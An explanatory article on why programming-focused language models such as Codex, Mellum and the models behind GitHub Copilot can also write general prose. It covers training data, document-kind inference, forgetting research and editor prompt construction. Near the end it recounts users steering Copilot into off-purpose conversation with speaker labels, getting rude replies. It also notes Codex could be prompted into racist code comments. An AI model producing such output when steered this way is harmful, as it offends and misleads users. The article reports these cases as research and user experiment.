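# Why language models built for programming can be used for general text, and what that means for limiting their use

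## What a code model is, and four senses in which it can be narrow

A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of writing to predict text. A user gives it a question or the beginning of a text, and the model continues from there. A code model is a language model trained mostly on source code, or adapted from a general model to write code. Programmers mainly use code models in two settings. In a code editor, the model suggests the next lines as the programmer types. In a coding agent, the model reads and writes files, runs commands and works through a task in many steps. GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, introduced the best-known such product, GitHub Copilot, in 2021.

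Many of these tools will also answer questions and write text unrelated to programming, even though their makers sell them only for that job. The explanation starts with how the models learned.

### How developers train a code model

A model reads text as tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The list affects how many tokens a program takes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, the first widely used code model, which OpenAI built starting from the token list of GPT-3, its general text model. That list was inefficient for code, chiefly because programs contain long runs of spaces. After OpenAI added tokens for such runs, the same code took about 30% fewer tokens.

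The basic training task is next-token prediction. Given the Python fragment `for i in range(`, the model assigns a probability to every token on its list, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This procedure doesn't depend on the text being a program, and would work the same way on a recipe. One consequence of this training is that a model tends to match the text in its prompt. Chen and colleagues found that when a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also asked for correct code.

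Developers apply this task in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model trains on a huge body of text and learns, for instance, that an indented block follows a line beginning with `def`. Continued pretraining repeats the task on a new mixture of data. Developers made Code Llama this way, by training Llama 2, a general model, further on code.

Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, selected set of examples. Chen and colleagues collected about 10,000 problems from programming contest and interview sites and about 40,000 more from open-source projects. They filtered out the ambiguous ones and trained Codex to produce the reference solutions. Codex then solved 37.7% of test problems on the first attempt, up from 28.8%.

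Reinforcement learning uses no reference text. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Code suits this well because a computer can run a program and check whether it passes its tests. JetBrains, which makes code editors, used reinforcement learning on mathematics and runnable coding tasks as the last stage of training for its model Mellum 2 (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

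A model's training data may be quite different at each of these stages, so "trained on code" means little unless we know which stage it refers to.

### The origin of Codex

The first famous code model grew out of a general one. While investigating GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers noticed that it could write simple Python programs from docstrings, the short plain-English descriptions that programmers put at the start of a function. Nobody had trained GPT-3 for programming and its programs were rudimentary, but the team guessed that a GPT model trained on far more code would do much better. In May 2020 they gathered Python files from 54 million public repositories (folders that each hold a software project) on GitHub, filtered 179 GB down to 159 GB, and trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters for 100 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues called this step fine-tuning. Continued pretraining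 is a better name, because the training run was so large and the task was still next-token prediction.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the model a function's first line and docstring, and the answer counts as correct only if the finished function passes all the tests for that problem, 7.7 on average. They reported that the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, an open general model half that size, solved 11.4%.

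GPT-J had no special training for code, but about 8% of the text in its pretraining collection came from GitHub. Its score suggests that a good deal of the programming ability of general models in 2021 came from code in their pretraining data. The comparison is loose, because the two general models differ in other ways too.

All of these scores are now out of date. HumanEval was already too easy to separate good models when *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025), the paper on JetBrains' first model of that name, reviewed coding tests. By the autumn of 2026 the strongest models could carry out long engineering tasks in real software, and *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's general model of that name scored 74% on DeepSWE v1.1, a demanding test.

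A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot at its launch. In its announcement that summer OpenAI described the training data as natural language together with billions of lines of source code, and credited Codex with "much of the natural language understanding of GPT-3". (The name has since moved on. An update on the web page for Chen and colleagues' paper announces a coding agent, also called Codex, in May 2025.)

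The first spillover was from text to code. A model built for general text turned out to be able to write a little Python, and a model specialised for code followed. General-purpose use of a code assistant, meaning use for tasks that neither are programming nor serve it, is spillover in the other direction.

### Four meanings of "narrow"

It is common to call a code model narrow, and the word can mean at least four things. They are easy to run together.

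A model can have narrow training data, meaning that it learned mostly from code. This is a matter of degree, because even a model trained only on repositories learns from comments and docstrings written in ordinary language. When Chen and colleagues trained a variant of Codex to write docstrings, one of its outputs was "I just found this function online".

A model can be narrow in its training objective, if training rewards something that exists only in programming. Next-token prediction is not narrow in this sense. Neither is fill-in-the-middle, although it is the method that suits code editors best. The developer cuts a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, and trains the model to supply the middle, which is what a programmer needs when there is already code below the cursor. The same can be done with an essay. In the first phase of Mellum 2's pretraining, Kojic and colleagues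 turned half of all documents, including web pages, into such exercises, and they did not restrict the method to source files until the last phase. A reward for passing a program's tests is a better candidate for a narrow objective, since prose has no tests to run.

A model can be narrow in the sense that its developer has tested only a narrow range of its skills. If a company publishes only programming scores, outsiders can't tell from those scores how well the model writes a letter, and the lack of a writing score is not evidence that it writes badly.

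Finally, a model can have a narrow product purpose, meaning that a company offers it for programming, in a tool for programmers. This narrowness comes from marketing and design, so a different product could use the same parameters the next day.

### A model trained from scratch on repositories

Among code models that large companies have released to programmers and documented in detail, the first Mellum comes as close as any to being narrow in every sense. JetBrains built it to complete code in its own editors, and set a target of answering 90% of requests within half a second. Pavlichenko and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 4 trillion tokens, nearly all of them from permissively licensed code. They turned half of the files into fill-in-the-middle exercises. Fine-tuning then used more realistic gaps of up to 700 characters, such as the body of a function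 or a loop, and a last stage trained the model to avoid completions that programmers would find unhelpful.

Mellum was tested just as narrowly. JetBrains' *Mellum-4b-sft-all*, the public description of one version, gives results on three benchmarks, all of which measure code completion. Yet the model also accepts prose. The stock example on the same page, which shows developers how to send the model a request, uses the prompt "Once upon a time,". Mellum's published scores don't measure how well it continues text like this.

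Even Mellum's training data included Wikipedia, which the team added for general knowledge and to help the model complete comments and quoted text. A tool for programmers has to handle some English, because programs contain it. The Wikipedia text makes Mellum an imperfect guide to what a model could learn from code alone.

Its successor did not stay narrow. Kojic and colleagues call Mellum 2 "a general-purpose language model specialized in software engineering", and its training data bear out both halves of the phrase:

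| Pretraining phase | Tokens (trillions) | Web and general knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 6.18 | 70% | 23% | 6% |
| Quality uplift | 2.79 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Capability sharpening | 1.69 | 23% | 59% | 18% |

Code dominates only at the end of training. Weighted by the length of each phase, the whole run was roughly 56% web and general text and 34% code, even though the model was meant for code editors. Its scores reflect this mix. Before any fine-tuning, Mellum 2 scored 70.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that the team used for comparison, scored 71.8%. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, Mellum 2 scored 41.5% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.5%, though the two were nearly level on another test of this kind.

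JetBrains had a commercial reason for the change. Programmers now expect an assistant to turn a written specification into code, explain a bug, call other tools and hold a conversation, and Kojic and colleagues argue that a competitive coding model must do all of these. So they included open-domain questions and reading comprehension in the fine-tuning data alongside the programming tasks. JetBrains offers the resulting model for summarising documents and answering questions as well as for work on code (*Mellum2 Goes Open Source*, 2026).

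### A general model with further training on code

Codex and Code Llama belong here, and they are the models people most easily misunderstand each other about. They look narrow to someone considering only the last stage of training, which for Codex was 159 GB of Python, but someone considering the whole history sees general models with extensive further training on code. Both views are right about the training they consider. The training objective stayed the same throughout, while the tests and the product were about code.

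Pavlichenko and colleagues treat Code Llama as an example of a common industry practice, adapting a general model for code. The practice continued into 2026, when GitHub Copilot's models included Raptor mini, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's general GPT-5 mini. OpenAI has also transferred abilities in the other direction. *Codex Models*, its guide to choosing a model for its coding agent, describes GPT-5.3-Codex as a specialised coding model and says that its coding capabilities "now also power GPT-5.4", a model for general professional work. It is hard to draw a firm line between code models and general models when the same developer transfers abilities between them.

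### A general model sold inside a code editor

On 9 November 2026 GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to its code assistant, Copilot, and recommended it for complex coding tasks across large codebases. Users can select it in Visual Studio Code, Xcode, Eclipse, the JetBrains editors and elsewhere. Two days later, Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced that Fable 5.2 was also beginning to appear in Microsoft's office assistant, where it works from an organisation's files, meetings and chats. A programmer and an accountant can thus be using the same model, although only the programmer is using it through a code assistant.

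OpenAI's models are also described both as coding models and as general ones. GitHub's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) says the two are "designed for agentic coding and code review". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents them as a new standard for professional work, and OpenAI sells them through an office product as well as through its coding agent. Both descriptions are accurate, and each covers the uses that the company's own customers pay for.

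Coding products now usually run on general models. Copilot began with a single model, Codex, and later moved to general frontier models. GitHub's *Under the hood* reports that GPT-4.1 was at one point the default even for code completion, Copilot's most specialised feature. The list of supported models that GitHub published in about May 2026 has 22 entries. Five are specific to code by name or by tuning, and the other 17 are general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Later additions have also been general models. In September GitHub (2026) recommended Claude Opus 5.5 to Copilot users for "knowledge work" as well as coding, and in November GitHub (2026) added Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. In about May 2026, the guide to OpenAI's own coding agent also recommended a general model, GPT-5.5, for most tasks and listed research and knowledge work among its strengths.

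Vendors have little reason to do otherwise while general models are so good at programming. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of overall capability and computes a separate index for software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the engineering index and GPT-6 Astra scored 164. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the overall index, and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked second. A model with broad abilities is not necessarily reliable, however. Hong (2026) gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

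Specialised models are still used mainly for autocompletion, where speed and cost matter most. Mellum is one example. Pavlichenko and colleagues also mention that by 2025 the editor companies Cursor and Windsurf had built their own completion models, while sending other requests to general models.

With that exception, most products called code assistants in 2026 were narrow only in purpose. Their documentation shows this directly for purpose and range of use. It shows much less about training data, because the companies behind the leading models do not publish the mixture, unlike JetBrains, which did so for Mellum 2. It is safe to infer, though not certain, that these models learned from text on all subjects, given what they can do and what their makers sell them for.

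### The claim about broad internet text

The simplest explanation of general-purpose use starts from that inference. In this account, people can use code assistants for general purposes because the models inside them learned from broad internet text (web pages, books and forums on all subjects, as distinct from the text in code repositories). Later training on code adds a skill and leaves the earlier ones largely in place, and labeling the product a code assistant does not change the model.

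This is plausible, but it could be wrong or only partly right. Repositories contain a lot of English, and a model might learn to write passable prose from that alone. Much of what looks like general ability might come from fine-tuning on conversations. Training on code might itself improve how a model handles other text.

These possibilities are hard to separate in a finished product such as Mellum 2. It scored well on general knowledge before fine-tuning, which seems to suggest that the web pages were responsible, but its developers had already mixed question-and-answer sets and instruction data into the later phases of pretraining. Starting from GPT-3 made Codex's training faster but did not make it any better at code, so a model's earlier training need not explain what it can do later. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare models that differ in their training data and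 in as little else as possible.

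## Why a model that predicts code can also write prose

### One task and one vocabulary

Next-token prediction works the same way on code and prose. The model's penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In bits, the penalty is 1 for a probability of one half and about 10 for a probability of one in a thousand. Training lowers the average penalty over all the text. The formula has no term for a document's language, and developers don't have to label anything as Python or English.

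The vocabulary doesn't separate code from prose either. Codex shared most of its token list with GPT-3 because Chen and colleagues wanted to reuse as much as possible of what GPT-3 had learned about text. A word like "return" can therefore be the same token in a sentence about library books and in the last line of a function.

Repositories also contain a lot of English. Programmers write comments, docstrings, README files that introduce projects, and long issue threads about bugs. A model needs some grammar to predict the next word of a comment, and it predicts a function better if it can use the docstring above it. Codex trained on Python files alone, so its English came from comments, docstrings and other text inside programs. The data for StarCoder, a later open code model, also included issue threads. The English in code files is not all about code. Chen and colleagues found that they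 could prompt Codex to write racist and denigrating remarks in code comments.

A model trained this way continues documents, and a document doesn't end when the programmer's problem is solved. To test Codex on single functions, Chen and colleagues had to cut off its output at certain strings, such as a new line beginning with `def` or a comment sign. Otherwise it kept writing more functions and statements.

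The order of text in the training documents also matters. Docstrings come before code in Python, so Codex readily wrote code from a docstring, but the team had difficulty getting it to write a docstring for finished code. They trained a separate variant to write docstrings, using examples with the docstring moved to the end, and graded 1,640 of its docstrings by hand. About 20% were correct, compared with 32% for the corresponding code-writing model. They suspected that part of the difference came from the training data, since programmers take less care over docstrings than over code.

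### Inferring the kind of document

A model that has learned from both code and prose can use the text so far as evidence of which one to continue. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical account of this. In its set-up, every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how the text unfolds. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model must in effect infer the concept from the opening words. In the paper's example, a prompt states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it to complete lists of that form.

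Written for a set of document kinds, the prediction is a weighted average:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | kind, text) × p(kind | text)

A model's prediction of the next token depends on two factors for each kind of document, such as code or prose. The first is what would come next if the document were of that kind. The second is how likely that kind is, given the text so far.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A user has a Python file open, and on the evidence of the file alone there is a 5% chance that prose comes next and a 95% chance that code does. The user then types a few lines of question and answer in English. Suppose that such lines are 200 times likelier in prose than in code. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by that ratio:

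(0.05 / 0.95) × 200 ≈ 10.5

Odds of 10.5 to 1 make prose about 91% probable. The model now predicts the next token by blending the prose and code continuations, with prose weighted about ten times as heavily, even though the filename still ends in `.py`.

Evidence builds up quickly because the ratios multiply. If the user typed three lines, each about six times more likely in prose than in code, the probability of prose would rise from 5% to 24%, then 64%, then 91%. If heavy training on code had cut the starting probability tenfold, to 0.5%, the same three lines would raise it to 50%, and a fourth would raise it to about 85%. In this picture, training on code can make a model much less likely to write prose by default, but a slightly longer prompt still gets it to do so.

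In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model only the marker that opens a document. Its first three outputs, which offer a glimpse of its starting probabilities, began as the title of a clinical trial report, a passage about the tale of Cinderella, and a Python file importing a mathematics library. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) shows that developers can make the kind of document explicit by putting each document's web address in front of it during training. The main effect was to group documents by source, and adding a suitable address to a prompt later steered the output. A file name at the top of an editor's prompt plausibly works the same way.

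The best evidence that training produces this weighing comes from artificial data, where the right answer is known. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token in sequences from an equal mix of three families of random sources, without telling them which family each sequence came from. The ideal predictor, which has the lowest expected penalty, averages the three families' predictions, weighted by how probable each family is given the sequence so far. After four tokens, four-layer networks came within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits of the ideal predictor in two runs, compared with about 0.019 for two-layer networks.

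The same work shows a limit. Feder and Urbanke trained networks on sequences with a fixed code for reading the symbols, then scrambled the symbols in the test. The ideal predictor for the original family should keep losing about 2.24 bits per token, however long the sequence. The network was still losing 2.31 after 1,024 tokens. By analogy, a prompt can shift a model towards a kind of text it learned in training, but signs that the document is a sonnet will help little if the model never learned to write sonnets.

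### Where this picture simplifies

Real files can mix code and prose. A docstring is English inside a Python file, and a tutorial is prose with code inside it. The mathematics can allow for this, since the documents Xie and colleagues describe also pass through changing hidden states under a fixed concept, much as a Python file alternates between comments and statements. The single figure of 5% does not account for this mixing, or for fine-tuning on conversations, which makes an answer the likely continuation of almost any question.

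It is also uncertain how closely real models follow the arithmetic. The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes documents from a particular statistical family and concepts distinct enough to tell apart, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. According to *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), experiments on natural language can't distinguish true Bayesian calculation from learned rules of thumb, because nobody knows the correct probabilities for ordinary text.

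*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found evidence against the exact version. A model that fills in missing data from its own predictions gains no information, so its forecast should stay the same on average. In a group of models that included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this held over short runs, but the forecasts drifted over longer ones. The weighing of document kinds is therefore best taken as a good approximation of what training rewards, and the 91% as a guide to direction and rough size.

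### How training on code weakens earlier abilities

None of this depends on a model retaining English from earlier training. But when developers train a general model further on code, as OpenAI did with Codex, the model uses the same parameters for code and prose, so an update that improves its prediction of code also changes how it handles prose. When this makes the model worse at prose, researchers call it forgetting, or interference.

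When a model seems to forget a task, training may have destroyed the ability or only made it harder to access. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. Knowledge should not disappear that fast, so the researchers suspected that the model still had it. They briefly retrained the model on half of the old examples and tested it on the other half, where it could do well only if it still held the answers. The results supported their view.

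In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues explain how this can happen. They trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, and then on new people whose answers overlapped only with B's. Recall of the facts about A collapsed. It partly recovered as training on the new people continued, even though A never reappeared in the training data, and then slowly declined.

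Their explanation is that the network's representations of all the facts share a component. When the new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, each update pushes every representation, including the old ones, in the same direction. The facts about A remain distinct from one another, but the output now favours the region containing the new answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, training undoes most of this shift because of the normalisation layers, which rescale internal values to a fixed size. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting damage. In a pretrained language model, the team restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update.

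Code also draws heavily on one part of the vocabulary, including brackets, keywords and indentation. If the same mechanism applies, much of the early damage from training on code would be a general push towards code-like output, similar to the lowered starting probability in the worked example. This extrapolates from facts about people to whole kinds of text, but results from a real code model are consistent with it.

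*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared the general Qwen2.5 models with Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made from them by continued pretraining on code. The study counted the answers that changed from right to wrong after the code training and those that changed from wrong to right, and corrected both counts for lucky guesses. None of the scored categories tested programming.

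| Model size (parameters) | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 50.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 7 billion | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| 14 billion | 71.8 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| 32 billion | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 |

The figures are percentage points of the whole question set. The 7-billion-parameter model got about an eighth of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. It also gave correct answers to nearly as many questions it had previously missed, so its average score hardly changed.

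Forgetting looked much worse when Harmon and colleagues put questions to the coder models in a plain chat format. When asked who the US president was, a coder model might answer and then continue into code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. Starting the prompt with a few example questions and answers removed much of the problem, as we would expect if the training had mainly changed the kind of document the model predicts by default.

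More specialised training reduced scores further. Two Nemotron models, which Nvidia tuned for reasoning about code, scored 17.7 and 14.9 points lower than the general assistants they started from.

### How English in the training data limits the loss

Forgetting depends heavily on whether the old kind of text keeps turning up. Researchers call the deliberate mixing-in of old data replay or rehearsal, and very little of it can be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on twelve kinds of text, one of which was code from GitHub. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's penalty on general web text, and fitted this formula for the penalty after the new training:

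L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

L₀ is the penalty before the new training, D the number of new training tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of old data in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. For GitHub code, B is 1,512 and α is 0.61. The middle term accounts for most of the forgetting, and it grows with more code and shrinks with more parameters. With 1% old data, the bracket 1 + B × p is about 16, so the model forgets as little as one 16 times its size would with no old data, and the middle term shrinks by a factor of about 5.5.

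The English in code files should have a similar effect. Training penalises the model for predicting comments and docstrings badly, so it gets some practice at English grammar even if the developer adds no web text. None of these experiments measured that effect, however, and there are two reasons to expect it to be weaker than that of the 1% in the formula. Bethune and colleagues replayed a sample of the original training data, whereas comments are a narrow sort of English. Their code sets were also small, at most 30 million tokens, while Codex trained on 100 billion.

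Marek and colleagues warn about the first of these. They fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on general knowledge and science. The drop almost disappeared when they had the original model write text and penalised the new model for changing its predictions on that text. But when they simply added next-token training on another developer's general text, the model forgot more than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. They tentatively suggest that this gave the model a second new collection of text to learn.

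Rehearsal through comments is also likely to be uneven. Code comments give a model practice in technical explanation but little in recipes or medieval history. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in general models trained on legal and German text. Losses were much larger in some categories of knowledge than in others, and a fixed share of replay reduced them without changing which categories lost most. The Qwen2.5-Coder results fit this only loosely. At all four sizes, the models lost more on questions about culture than on those about science and technology, but losses in the liberal arts were about as small as those in science.

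Small networks can lose an old skill completely when they learn a new one. When Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter model on four arithmetic and sorting tasks in turn, it lost each old task entirely unless later training included examples of it. Forgetting also depends on a model's spare capacity. A model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had none left, so it could improve its Spanish only by losing English, while a model of the same kind trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish and keep its English.

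Developers have their own reason to keep general text in the training data, since it can make a model better at programming. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general data also improved performance on the new task. In the best case, the model needed about half as much new data to do equally well. JetBrains kept some general text even in the last, code-heavy phase of Mellum 2's pretraining. A developer who wanted a coding assistant to lose its general abilities would have to give up this improvement in programming.

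### Inheritance, repository English and transfer

A code assistant's ability to write a decent paragraph may have come from any of three sources, which people often confuse because they look the same in a finished product.

Inheritance means that the model learned to write from broad text before it was trained on code, and kept the ability. If a version of Code Llama can discuss the causes of the First World War, inheritance is the obvious explanation, because code repositories contain little about the war. The general model it was built from should then be able to discuss them too, and training on code should have left that ability the same or weaker.

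A model may also learn English from code repositories. If so, a model trained only on repositories could write prose, but it would write in the style of documentation and bug reports, and would write best about software. If a developer removed the comments, docstrings and README files before training, the model should lose most of this ability.

Transfer is the stronger claim that learning code improves other abilities, such as keeping track of a long chain of steps. The improvement should appear even in a model that already writes good English, and even when the comments are removed from its training code. Learning code should also help more with reasoning than with facts, because programs such as sorting algorithms don't contain facts like the capital of Portugal.

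| Source of the ability | Non-code scores after training on code | If developers strip the English from the code | Where it should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Same or lower | More forgetting | Any subject in the earlier text |
| Repository English | Higher, if the model had little English before | Ability mostly goes | Software topics, documentation style |
| Transfer | Higher, even if its English was already good | Improvement stays | Reasoning and structure more than facts |

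All three can contribute to a single answer, but they have different consequences for anyone who wants to limit a code assistant. A developer could avoid inherited general ability by training a model from scratch on code, but the English in repositories would still teach it some of that ability. If transfer is large, even training on code with no English would improve some general skills.

Harmon and colleagues call the points that Qwen2.5-Coder gained "backward transfer", a term they use for any question that a model newly gets right. They note that such gains often reflect knowledge the model already had and now produces more readily.

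### Did Codex pay for code with English?

In 2021, TechTalks' *OpenAI Codex shows the limits of large language models* gave a simpler account. It said that Codex had gained its accuracy in programming "at the cost of poor natural language processing capabilities", while GPT-3 could write about many topics but not "a single line of code". The article drew on the "no free lunch" theorem, which it took to mean that a model loses performance as it gains breadth.

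Training on so much Python without deliberately revisiting general text very probably made Codex lose some of GPT-3's general knowledge. It must also have made Codex continue ambiguous prompts with code by default. Someone who typed an ordinary question and got back a function would reasonably have concluded that the model was bad at English.

The theorem doesn't support the rest of the argument. It concerns performance averaged over every possible problem, most of which have no pattern to learn, so it doesn't show whether a model that improves at Python must get worse at English. That depends on how much spare capacity the model has and which skills the new data gives it practice in. Codex was trained on about eight tokens of code per parameter, so the evidence from Marek and colleagues suggests that a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain a large loss of English ability. The contrast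 with GPT-3 was also exaggerated, because GPT-3 could write simple programs.

TechTalks reported no test of Codex's prose. A fair test would have given Codex and a GPT-3 model of equal size the same English questions, first on their own and then after a few worked examples. If Codex had failed only without the examples, that would have shown that it could still write English.

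## How editor features and coding agents carry requests that are not about code

In 2021, few people could ask Codex questions in English directly. Most programmers used the model through GitHub Copilot, which built the prompt from the files they had open. So whether a general question reaches a code model, and in what form, depends on the editor as well as the model's training.

### What an inline request contains

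Inline generation is the editor feature that writes a continuation or an edit at the cursor. When the user pauses typing, the editor builds a prompt in the background, sends it to the model and shows the reply in grey. The user presses Tab to accept it.

According to GitHub (2023), Copilot built its prompts with algorithms that picked out snippets and comments that looked relevant, ranked and filtered them, and joined the best ones together. The first version used only the text before the cursor in the file the user was editing. Later versions added the text after the cursor and similar passages from other open files. Recall's *An inside look at how GitHub uses LLMs, fine-tuning, and prompt engineering* (2024), a summary of a GitHub talk, also lists the file path and the programming language as parts of the prompt.

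No part of such a request has to contain code. Here are two invented requests, one from a programming project and one from a letter:

| Part of the request | Programming project | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| File path and language | `billing/invoice.py`, Python | `landlord.md`, Markdown |
| Text before the cursor | The first line and docstring of a function | "Dear Ms Okafor, the boiler has been broken since" |
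| Text after the cursor | The next function | "Yours sincerely" |
| Passages from other open files | A similar function | A paragraph of an earlier letter |

In 2023 all of this had to fit into about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words of English, which is plenty for a letter though little for a software project. GitHub attributed the limit to speed, since a suggestion is useless if it arrives after the programmer has typed the line.

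A model can use the text after the cursor only if it has had fill-in-the-middle training. The editor labels the text before and after the gap so that the model can tell them apart. GitHub gave some users a version that used the text after the cursor and others the old version, and users accepted 10% more of the new version's suggestions. In the letter, the closing line makes the model likely to finish the complaint within a sentence or two.

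Before this method existed, users had to improvise. In iter.ca's *How good is Codex?*, an early test of the model, a programmer put question marks where code was missing and asked Codex what they stood for. One attempt produced the right multiplication, but a more typical answer added two variables that did not exist.

The search through other open files looks for text similar to what surrounds the cursor. GitHub found that a very low bar for similarity gave the best suggestions, and that even a poor match was better than none. The feature raised acceptance of suggestions by 5%. In another article, GitHub (2023) quotes its engineer Berryman on pulling in "similar texts" from neighbouring tabs. A search of that kind should match two letters to a landlord as readily as two functions.

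An editor also needs a way to end the suggestion, usually a stop sequence, which is a string that ends the output. Chen and colleagues used stop sequences when they tested Codex. For a function, the programmer at iter.ca suggested stopping at the first closing brace with the same indentation as the prompt. For a document in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in mathematics, the natural place to stop was the command that ends the document. Without such a stop, Codex once finished a LaTeX document and continued into a Python program that treated everything above it as a quoted string. Prose has no closing brace, but an editor can cut it off at a line break, a blank line or a maximum length, so inline suggestions in prose tend to be a sentence or a short paragraph.

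### Where plain English gets in

*What is GitHub Copilot*, a page of Microsoft's training course, describes two ways to prompt Copilot. A user can type a comment in a code file, such as a request for a web service with pages for products and customers, or type text in a Markdown file and wait a few seconds. Markdown is a simple way to mark headings and lists in ordinary text, and programmers use it for README files.

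A user can write anything in a code comment or a Markdown file, and the editor will pass it on to the model. An editor can't stop passing on comments without breaking the product, and software that only checks for a comment sign can't distinguish a description of a function from a question about the French Revolution. In Markdown, most legitimate content is prose anyway.

Inline chat makes it easier than plain completion to send requests that are not about code. The user selects some text, opens a small box at the cursor and types an instruction, and the model returns a new version of the selection. With plain completion, the user has to phrase a request as the beginning of a document that would naturally contain the answer. In inline chat, the user can write "make this shorter and more polite", and the selection can be a paragraph from a grant application as easily as a function.

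Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has offered an experimental setting that opens inline chat "as soon as a line mostly consists of words". This is a sensible guess, since programmers rarely write a bare English sentence in the middle of a program unless they want something done. The editor is therefore using a rough test for prose to prompt the user for a request.

### What early users got out of Copilot

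Users found these channels quickly. The people who wrote about it were mostly programmers describing what had amused or impressed them, so their accounts show what was possible but not how often people used Copilot this way or how often it failed.

The best known example dates from January 2022. In *How I Broke GitHub Copilot, And Got It To Talk*, Nov describes typing a simple question into a blank text file and getting no response. When he added a speaker's name, or set the text out as questions and answers, Copilot replied readily, with a slightly different conversation each time. We would expect this if the model weighs which kind of document it is continuing, since the labels are much stronger evidence of a conversation than a lone question is.

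Nov also got Copilot to continue number series, summarise Wikipedia pages and suggest subjects for blog posts. When he typed the opening of a poem by Robert Frost, Copilot reproduced some of it and then made up the rest. Capitalisation affected the tone of the conversation, and capitals produced the rudest replies. The results astonished him because he believed that OpenAI had trained Codex only on open-source code. But Codex had started from GPT-3, which makes the poem much less surprising.

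His most practical discovery was that typing "Pseudo code:" after a piece of code made Copilot describe it in plain English. One description covered a line below the cursor. Copilot was probably still sending only the text before the cursor then, in which case the model had predicted the line without receiving it.

The same post also appeared as *Github Copilot Wants to Play Chess Instead of Code*, and people sometimes cite it as a case of Copilot playing chess, but it doesn't describe a game. A reader who tried the question-and-answer format reported a less lively conversation, with replies of about a word each. When asked where it was, Copilot answered "google.com".

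Another programmer set the file type to Markdown, typed the outline of a blog post, and had Copilot fill it in. Copilot could write a couple of sentences from a word or two, and it produced a complete post. The sentences were usable, but Copilot supplied unusable facts, including an author nobody had heard of and a date of April Fools' Day 2020. It also kept writing about itself.

In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user typed general knowledge questions into Visual Studio Code, including one about the most dangerous volcano. Copilot answered them despite several typos. The user thought it no substitute for a chatbot because it had no memory of the conversation. However, earlier questions and answers stayed in the file above the cursor, so Copilot could include them in the next prompt as long as there was room.

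*Writing with github copilot*, a short 2023 post by someone who writes about philosophy and logic, describes regular use of Copilot. The post calls it "definitely useful for more technical writing" and shows it filling in one clause of a proof by induction. Such proofs often repeat nearly the same wording for each case, which suits a tool that continues patterns. The post makes no similar claim about ordinary philosophical argument.

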